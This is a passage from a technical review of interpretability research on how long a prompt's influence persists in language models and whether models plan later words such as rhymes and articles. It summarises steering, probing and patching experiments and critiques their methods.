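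The size of the change to the prompt made little difference to the rate at which its influence faded. In the last layer of the trained 160-million-parameter model, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The kind of change mattered somewhat more, with α at 0.65 for translations and 0.59 for paraphrases. When two effects fade at the same rate, the one that starts out larger still reaches further. If one starts out ten times as large as the other and both fade with α = 0.7, the larger one falls to any given threshold at 27 times the distance.

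The rate also depends on the text that follows. When Xiang shuffled the continuation's sentences, the last-layer exponents of the billion-parameter Pythia fell by about 0.1. This may be because coherent text gives the deep layers more relevant recent material to attend to, but Xiang did not test that explanation.

### The late slowdown in Qwen

A single exponent describes the trained Qwen models less well. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the exponent drops in every layer of the smaller model. It drops to 0.24 in the first layer, so doubling the distance there removes only 15 per cent of the difference, and to between 0.23 and 0.57 in the other layers.

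Xiang ruled out three explanations for the slowdown. The correction for sampling noise described earlier did not remove it. Trained models often attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, but giving both prompts the same first token did not remove the slowdown either. Shuffling the continuation's sentences also made no difference.

In the first layer, the cause seems to be positional. Attention to the prompt falls roughly as 1/h on average but swings about 30 per cent above and below that trend, and the difference between the states follows the swings. It falls unusually fast between 512 and 1,024 tokens and unusually slowly after that. Xiang suspects that the way Qwen encodes position causes this but has not shown it. The larger Qwen needs another explanation, because the difference keeps fading quickly in its first two layers while the fading slows in most of the others.

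### When the model writes the text

In a separate test, the models wrote their own continuations. For each of three hand-written scenes, Xiang sampled 32 continuations per prompt and trained a classifier to identify the prompt from the words in a short stretch of a continuation. Differences between the prompts in detail, phrasing and genre became undetectable, but after 512 tokens the classifier still identified the prompt's language 81 per cent of the time for Qwen and 84 per cent for Pythia, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

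When the text is fixed, the effect of the prompt's language fades at nearly the same rate as the effect of a one-word change. A French prompt probably keeps the output in French because it leads to French words, which lead to more French words. Even so, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations per scene switched language, mostly to Chinese. The test is small, and a classifier that only counts words could miss subtler traces of the prompt.

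*Beyond the Opening* (2026) describes a similar effect in reasoning models, where the first word of the written reasoning, such as "First" or "Okay", influences how long the reasoning runs.

### Poems scored under a second prompt

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured fading in the output probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 100-token poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and recorded how much each token's probability changed. The average change was 0.010 when the new prompt was a reworded request for the poem and 0.034 when it asked the model to rate the poem.

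For the rating prompt, they fitted an exponential with a floor to the average change at positions 10 to 100:

y = 0.0427 × e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016.

At a rate of 0.0083, the influence above the floor halves every 84 tokens. The 95 per cent interval for the rate corresponds to half-lives of 38 to 98 tokens, and the interval for the floor runs from 0 to 0.0165. The uncertainties are linked, because a faster decline toward a higher floor looks much like a slower decline toward zero.

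The decay rate was unstable in later runs with more prompts. Across 12 pairings of a writing prompt with a rating prompt, it ranged from 0.009 to 0.057, which correspond to half-lives of 77 and 12 tokens. One pairing was essentially the same as the original, but its half-life was 33 tokens, compared with 84 in the original run. Marklová and colleagues call the behavior of these parameters "relatively chaotic" and draw no conclusion from them.

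The experiment was repeated on four other models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct and EuroLLM-9B, the curve for the rating prompts fell toward the curve for the reworded requests, as in Llama. In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two curves did not converge within 100 tokens. The difference between prompts may last much longer in those models, or level off above zero. Chat training alone doesn't explain why the models differ, because Mistral-7B-Instruct had it too.

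### Why 100 tokens cannot settle the shape

Xiang's power law and Marklová and colleagues' exponential do not clearly conflict, because either shape would fit the poem data about equally well. The fitted exponential only halves over the whole range, from 0.041 at position 10 to 0.020 at position 100. The power law 3.59/(x + 78) passes through the same two values and stays within 0.002 of the exponential between them. Judging from the reported quality of the fit, the individual averages scatter around the exponential by about the same amount.

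The curves separate further out. At position 500, the exponential with its floor gives 0.0023 and the power law gives 0.0062, so 500-token poems would help tell them apart much more than additional 100-token poems would.

Xiang's measurements cover a longer range. From 16 to 1,024 tokens, a power law with an exponent of 0.6 falls to 8 per cent of its starting value, while an exponential with a half-life of 84 tokens and no floor would fall to 0.02 per cent. The small models Xiang tested clearly do not follow that exponential, but they differ from Llama-3.1-8B, and Xiang measured hidden states, whereas Marklová and colleagues measured probabilities.

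Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, used language models to measure how much earlier text helps predict later text in ten collections of human writing and speech, then subtracted the benefit that the same words gave in scrambled order. From 10 to nearly 1,000 tokens, the benefit per token fell roughly as 1/d with distance d, and a power law fitted better than a pure exponential in all ten collections. This result describes how useful context is in human language, not the effect of disturbing a model. It also cannot fully explain Xiang's curves, because untrained models have learned nothing about language and still show a power law.

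Barenholtz's controls also show that an apparent power law in raw perplexity is not enough to establish long-range structure. Raw perplexity appeared to follow a power law as the context grew even on random sequences with no such structure. The pattern disappeared only after Barenholtz subtracted the scrambled baseline.

The shape of the decay may differ in models without attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state and multiplies that state by a matrix at every step. If each step kept 99 per cent of a disturbance, the disturbance would decay exponentially, halving about every 69 tokens. But Mamba's matrices change with the input, so the rate can vary from token to token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) computes a score for each token's influence in Mamba, but the score adds up the effects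 on all later outputs, so it doesn't show how influence changes with distance.

### After steering stops

Steering experiments come closer to measuring the effect of a single hidden state, but Zhu and Zhu's one-token steering does not show how much of that effect the cache carries.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured the cache's contribution directly. Vitenko added a steering vector to the layer-20 state of Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model, at every paragraph break to discourage it from rechecking its work. Vitenko then ran 789 of the steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with the vector and once without. Both runs used the same text, so this is a fixed-text response.

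An edit typically changed the probability of the token right after it by a factor of 793. At all other tokens, which the edits could affect only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 per cent of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. Yet when the model wrote freely, the same vector shortened its answers to school mathematics problems by 46 per cent. Most of the vector's lasting effect therefore seems to come from changing the first word of a paragraph, for instance by preventing a "Wait". The model then continues from what it has written.

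This is the best available evidence that edited states have little lasting effect through the cache, but it is limited. The edits were made at layer 20 of a 28-layer model, so they changed the cached keys and values only in the layers above it. Many tokens in a worked solution are almost certain with or without the edits, and a token with a probability of 0.99 cannot become much more likely. The 0.9 per cent of ratios outside the range amount to about 17,000 tokens, and Vitenko does not report how far they were from the nearest edit. Each answer also contained dozens of edits, so the result does not isolate the effect of editing one state.

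Vitenko tested single edits over a short distance. A weak edit at one paragraph break, designed to encourage doubt, raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8 to 35.1 per cent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. Neither study shows how the effect of one edited state changes with distance.

### From a whole prompt to one state

A result from Zhu and Zhu suggests that some of the findings on prompts should carry over to changes in internal states. They prove that, for a single attention head with everything else held fixed, changing one existing state in the right way can have exactly the same effect as adding one token to the prompt. The right change depends on which position reads the state. At another position, the match can be inexact, with an error at most proportional to how far that position's query is from the queries that match exactly. Imitating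 several prompt tokens is harder.

Dilution should also apply to a single state, but the effect of one state should be much smaller than that of a whole prompt. At a distance of 100 tokens, uniform attention would put 22 per cent of its weight on a 28-token prompt at the start of a text and 1 per cent on a single token there. Even Xiang's one-word changes affect more than one state, because every prompt position after the changed word can attend to it.

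The exponents do not apply if the altered state is in the middle of a text. Suppose an experimenter alters the state at position 500. Under uniform attention, that state gets 1/501 of the attention at the next position and 1/600 at position 600, a fall of 17 per cent. The response would be tiny but almost flat, because 500 tokens came before it. Experimenters should therefore report where in the text they made the change and compare states at similar positions.

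Real attention is selective, so an average curve can hide large effects on a few tokens. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found that text more than 2,000 tokens back barely improved an older model's predictions on average, but still helped with words that had last appeared that far back. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in the heading "Chapter V". When the researchers changed the previous heading, 2,300 tokens earlier, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the probability of that "V" fell by a factor of a thousand or more.

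### Slow fading is not planning

Xiang's untrained networks are the clearest reason not to treat a slow decline as evidence of planning. Their weights are random, so they cannot plan, yet the prompt's effect fades more slowly in them than in trained models. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still detect a one-character change to the prompt in untrained Qwen, but not in the trained version.

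Trained models can also show long-lasting effects without planning, as they do with French prompts. The chapter heading affects a word 2,300 tokens later because the model can look back at the heading for the number when it generates that word. This doesn't require the model to have represented "Chapter V" while writing "Chapter IV".

Influence that fades quickly on average also doesn't rule out planning, because an exponent fitted to the average over many texts and positions, like the moving average discussed earlier, could hide a response concentrated at a rhyme word.

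## Tests of whether a planned word shapes the words before it

Rhyming verse is useful for studying planning because an experimenter knows in advance which later word matters. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the next line should end in a word such as "rabbit" or "habit", and the words before it have to make that ending sensible. A strict test for planning checks that a hidden state represents the ending before the model writes it, that changing this state changes the ending, and that the words in between change to suit the new ending.

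Experiments often don't test whether the earlier words change to lead to the new planned word. Suppose an experimenter replaces a model's planned "rabbit" with "green". If the model then writes "His hunger was like a starving green", only the ending has changed. If it writes "His hunger left him looking pale and green", the earlier words lead to the new ending. The earlier words could also change but lead to "rabbit" just as well as to "green", and counting the changed words would not distinguish that case from planning.

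### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most later work on planned rhymes builds on *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The study used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates part of a model with a large set of "features", in this case 30 million. Only a few features are active at once, and each tends to respond to one recognizable concept. The researchers traced which features contributed to each word the model wrote.

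Given the carrot line, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Much of the computation behind "rabbit" took place at the newline token, before the second line began. At that token, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers then suppressed both words' features and added a "green" feature from another poem, testing this change at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

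The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They promoted features that usually precede phrases such as "like a", which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different middle that led to "habit". This example therefore passes all three parts of the test.

The researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time. With so few poems, the true rate could plausibly be about 55 to 85 per cent. The earlier words suited the new ending in "Upon the meadow's verdant green" but not in "who tried to be helpful and green", a line about a bot named Claude.

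The study shows that planning can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the relevant features. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published cases are a biased sample.

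### Two criteria for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into two criteria that a program can largely check. They used sparse autoencoders, which also break a model's internal activity into features. The first criterion, future-token encoding, requires a feature that directly promotes a later token. The second, precursor influence, requires that suppressing this feature changes the next token the model writes and at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

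Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but nothing in the model met both criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, which they call improvisation. Although this was a single prompt, the result shows that a good rhyme is not in itself evidence of a plan.

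They then tested 60 short programming tasks that the chat-trained version of the model could solve. The model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11. They gave the other 36 neither label. In some unclear cases, the later token already appeared in the prompt, and in others, suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

In one task that the researchers labelled as planning, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. While the model was predicting the comma in "sorted(marks,", a feature was already promoting the "1" that would appear eight tokens later to specify the second element. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

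This example also shows a weakness in the criteria. Once the model closes the bracket, for whatever reason, the "1" no longer fits, so any disturbance that changes the comma would probably remove the "1" too. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would show how often that happens. And the criteria require only that the old target disappear, not that the new tokens suit a new one.

The base version of the model, which lacks chat training, wrote the wrong formula on a task about tetrahedral numbers. It had features for both the correct token "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula, which is harder to explain as general damage. The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If the two groups were equally hard for it, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent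 of the time, but the planning tasks may simply be harder.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

English articles provide a much shorter test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In 105 cases, including this one, the expected answer ("accountant" here) needs "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Larger models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it.

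Transcoder features for the upcoming noun were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default. Averaging over all cases would therefore understate the effect on "an". For example, if the effect were 0.4 on the 105 "an" cases and zero on the rest, the average over all 458 would be 0.09.

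Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. When they multiplied the noun's features while holding all other features fixed, the intervention did harm as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through other features, including some that promote the article.

Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That seems less likely in the other English test, which uses sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to choose "is" when the answer was 1, but they went on to write things like "there are 1 dog", so they could produce the right number without having used it to choose the verb.

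A Spanish test with "el" and "la" was much less successful. The models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those features had little effect.

Maar and colleagues tested whether a planned noun affects the choice of "a" or "an" before it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", in which one noun takes "an" and the other takes "a". For each pair, they built a steering vector from questions about the two nouns and added it at a single token near the end of a new question. In all 23 models, this shifted both the noun and the article before it in the expected direction.

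This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the two nouns in every pair also take different articles. A vector from "eye" to "heart" may encode "say a" as well as "say heart", and the "say a" part alone would change the article. Removing the component shared by all vectors toward "a" nouns would help separate the two effects.

In a small experiment, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering the model toward the answer "1" made it write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they supplied "is" without steering, Gemma never wrote "1", so the steered state must have affected the number by a route other than the written verb alone. Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, found that Qwen3-14B tends to write "1" after an experimenter supplies "is". The keys question was unusually responsive to steering, which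 changed the number in at most 9 per cent of answers across all the test questions.

### Whether the line suits its rhyme

Rhymed couplets put more words between the plan and the planned word. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, they suppressed features for that line's rhyme sound and boosted features for a different sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The earlier words of the second line also changed, by more than they would from random sampling alone.

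To test whether the earlier words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from each original line and its steered version, then had the steered model finish both. If the steered version's earlier words led toward the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them than after the original words. The rates were about the same, so the earlier words had apparently not changed to suit the new ending.

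The models' internal features suggest an explanation, which is that the models collect the sound of the rhyme too late to prepare much for it. Shortly before the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line end cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and collect the sound. Boosting these features near the start of the second line made the rhyme arrive more than two words early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

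The larger models showed signs of planning a few words ahead. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued ordinary prose. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the continuations contained the word, made sense, and had earlier words adapted to it.

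Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They steered between ten rhyme sounds by adding a vector at one token, and in most models the new rhyme appeared about as often as the natural rhyme did without steering. They then removed the first line and the final word, leaving only a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model had written those words to lead to an "-ick" rhyme, it should supply "trick" or a similar word more often than chance from the fragment alone. Every model did better than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the natural one.

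A model could pass this test without planning if it ends a line wherever a rhyme happens to fit. Suppose an "-ight" word would come naturally 30 per cent of the time at one position in ten, and never at the others, so that the average chance is 3 per cent. If a model doesn't look ahead but ends its lines at those positions, its lines will lead to an "-ight" word 30 per cent of the time. This is ten times the average, even though the model didn't choose any earlier word to prepare for the rhyme.

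The same bias would have favored a positive result in Hanna and Ameisen's test, since the steered lines also ended where the new rhyme fitted. They still found no clear difference, so their result is fairly good evidence against strong backward planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and weaker evidence about other model families. A better removal test would cut every line after the same number of words, such as four, and measure how often the model's completion ends in the target rhyme.

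Maar and colleagues also have evidence that avoids this bias. They fed the models unsteered second lines and measured how much steering changed the predictions at each token (a fixed-text response). Steering changed predictions at many positions before the rhyme, which shows that it influences the words in between. It doesn't show that the words steering favored would lead to the new rhyme.

### The rhyme word or the line break

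Ma and Rui asked where the model holds information about the rhyme when it uses it. They trained probes to predict the second line's final word, which came on average 8 tokens after the newline. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe at the newline did much better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

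They then patched in states from prompts that called for a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of second lines that ended in the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

| Model | Last word of first line replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

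The newline had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the newline's state at layer 33 alone redirected 63 per cent of the rhymes (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent.

Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the last word to the newline. Changing only what those heads copied redirected 57 per cent of the rhymes, which was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. The three heads that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect without the other two.

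The two percentages for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100 because the newline's state depends on the last word's states, so replacing the last word's states at all layers also changes the newline's state. Replacing them only at layers above about 30 had little effect, presumably because the information had already reached the newline.

A probe's success at the newline in the other models therefore does not reliably show that the model uses the state there. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar result in a task from Dong and colleagues, in which a model introduces an animal into a story. Their probe predicted the animal well in some models. But when they replaced all the states at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the new animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time. The model may still have chosen an animal by then, because earlier positions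 may have held copies of the information.

### Whether the two patching results conflict

The summaries of the two studies seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Ma and Rui conclude that only one of the models they tested has a causally active planning site at the newline, and that every other model conditions on the rhyme word throughout.

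Both studies intervened at the last word of the first line and at the newline, and their measurements largely agree. Both found that the last word has a strong effect in most models, and that the newline has a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B but not in the Qwen3 or Llama models. Maar and colleagues also found a newline effect in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

Researchers disagree about what an effect at the last word of the first line means. Maar and colleagues count it as evidence that the model has represented the coming rhyme. But replacing the state of "fright" with that of "fear" in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so a model that looks back at "fright" only when it produces the rhyme would show the same effect. A newline, however, has no sound of its own, so if its state determines the rhyme, the model must have moved information about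 the sound there before it began the second line.

Ma and Rui's more cautious reading is the better one here, but their experiment does not fully test for planning. The prompts supplied the first three words of the second line, and they scored only the final rhyme, so they cannot say whether the newline state shaped the words between those three and the rhyme.

Together, the two studies make a stronger case for Gemma-3-27B than either does alone. When Maar and colleagues steered the model at the newline, its lines led to the new rhyme about as well as when they steered at the last word. This result may still be biased by where lines end. The newline is also not the model's only source for the rhyme, since blocking attention to either the newline or the last word left its rhyming and planning scores fairly high. The scores collapsed only when attention to both was blocked.

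At the newline, Gemma-3-27B seems to store something closer to a sound than a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer it between the rhyming words "light" and "night", they could change the probability of a given word by at most 50 percentage points, and in Gemma-2-9B by at most 20. These experiments suggest that storing a specific word, as Haiku was found to do, may require a more capable model.

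### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

These experiments all examine models that have already been trained. In 2024, Wu and colleagues asked whether training favors computing features for later use. They distinguished pre-cached features, which a model learns because they help at later positions, from breadcrumbs, which help with the present prediction and also happen to be useful later.

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error over all positions. If Lⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ is the copy of the weights used at position i, the adjustment follows the sum

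Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve the present prediction. The terms with j > i encourage pre-caching, because they change the computation at one position to reduce errors at later ones. Myopic training leaves out the j > i terms. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but its training doesn't reward those positions for being useful later. The "myopia gap" is the difference in error between the best ordinary model and the best myopic one.

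To see how large the gap can be, Wu and colleagues built a task that strongly favors pre-caching. At each position, a small two-layer transformer received a random number and a switch. It had to output the number if the switch was off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x if the switch was on. The efficient solution is to compute the sine for each number as it arrives, in the first layer, and add up the stored results in the second. A model that stores nothing in advance has to compute ten sines at once.

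Ordinary models stored the sines, and their scaled error was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary models stored the sines even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, which gives a sine about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed.

The gap was much smaller for language, though it grew with model size. Wu and colleagues caution that a small gap shows only that a model could do about as well without pre-caching, so a particular model might still pre-cache. The largest model in their language experiments had 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than Gemma-3-27B.

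The information about the sound of "fright" at the word itself is probably a breadcrumb, or simply part of how the model represents the word. The sound information at the newline is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the model is predicting the first word of the next line there, and the rhyme seldom helps much with that. Comparing an ordinary model with a myopic one of the same size would test this, but training a myopic model with 27 billion parameters would be expensive.

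Pre-caching a word also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it to choose the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the incentive to do so. If a model in training wrongly favors "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training a model on text it writes itself might create more pressure to plan. Maar and colleagues' finding of higher planning scores in chat-trained models than in base models fits this idea, but chat training also changes many other things.

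### Aligning responses to the planned word

In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the effect of steering at the newline. On four couplets, they changed only the output of these heads at a point where the steered and unsteered lines diverged, which recovered 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the next token's scores. The heads attend to the last word and the newline of the first line throughout the second line, so the model has access to the rhyme all along. But the heads usually make a significant difference only toward the end of the second line, as it approaches the planned word.

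Averaging by horizon can hide such a peak, because lines differ in length. Suppose a disturbance at the newline raises the probability of a new rhyme at the last word by 0.40 and that of a suitable word just before it by 0.10, with no earlier effect. If the last word is equally likely to fall at each horizon from 7 to 11, the average response is 0.02 at horizon 6, 0.10 at horizons 7 to 10, and 0.08 at horizon 11, which looks like a weak, diffuse influence. Counting backward from the last word in each line recovers the true values of 0.40 and 0.10.

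Another problem with an iterated one-step model is that its linear map has fixed coefficients. Its predicted response therefore depends only on distance, and cannot peak at horizon 7 in a short line and horizon 11 in a long one. With few lags, the model can also miss a delayed peak, as shown earlier. A separate comparison at each position avoids both problems if the researcher lines up the positions first.

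*Internal Planning in Language Models* finds that predictions draw mostly on recent computation. This is compatible with such peaks, because an average over ordinary tokens gives little weight to the few positions where a model might use something it stored much earlier.

Aligning runs can itself bias the results if the disturbance moves the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features for an approaching line end, the rhyme came early. In a free-running experiment, comparing each run at its own last word would then compare different points in the sentence, and excluding runs that never finish the line would make the result depend on which runs finished. A safer outcome measure is whether the second line ends in the target rhyme within, say, 20 tokens, with unfinished lines counted as failures.

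The researcher can hold the text fixed by running the model on the original line with and without the disturbance, then measuring the total probability of the target rhyme words at the line's last position in each run. The same two runs also show how much the disturbance changes the predictions one, two and three words earlier. Repeating the measurement with a line the model wrote under the disturbance would show whether the result depends on the chosen text.

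To test whether the earlier words suit the target, the researcher can compare two openings of the same length, one written under the disturbance and one without it. Let c′ and c be their first four words, and let P be the undisturbed model's probability of ending the line in the target rhyme when it cannot see the first line of the couplet. The quantity

log P(target | c′) − log P(target | c)

is positive if the disturbance produced an opening that leads to the target more readily. If c′ gives a 6 per cent chance and c gives 3 per cent, the difference is 0.69. Doing the same calculation for an unrelated rhyme shows whether the new opening favors the target in particular or merely makes rhyming words in general more likely.
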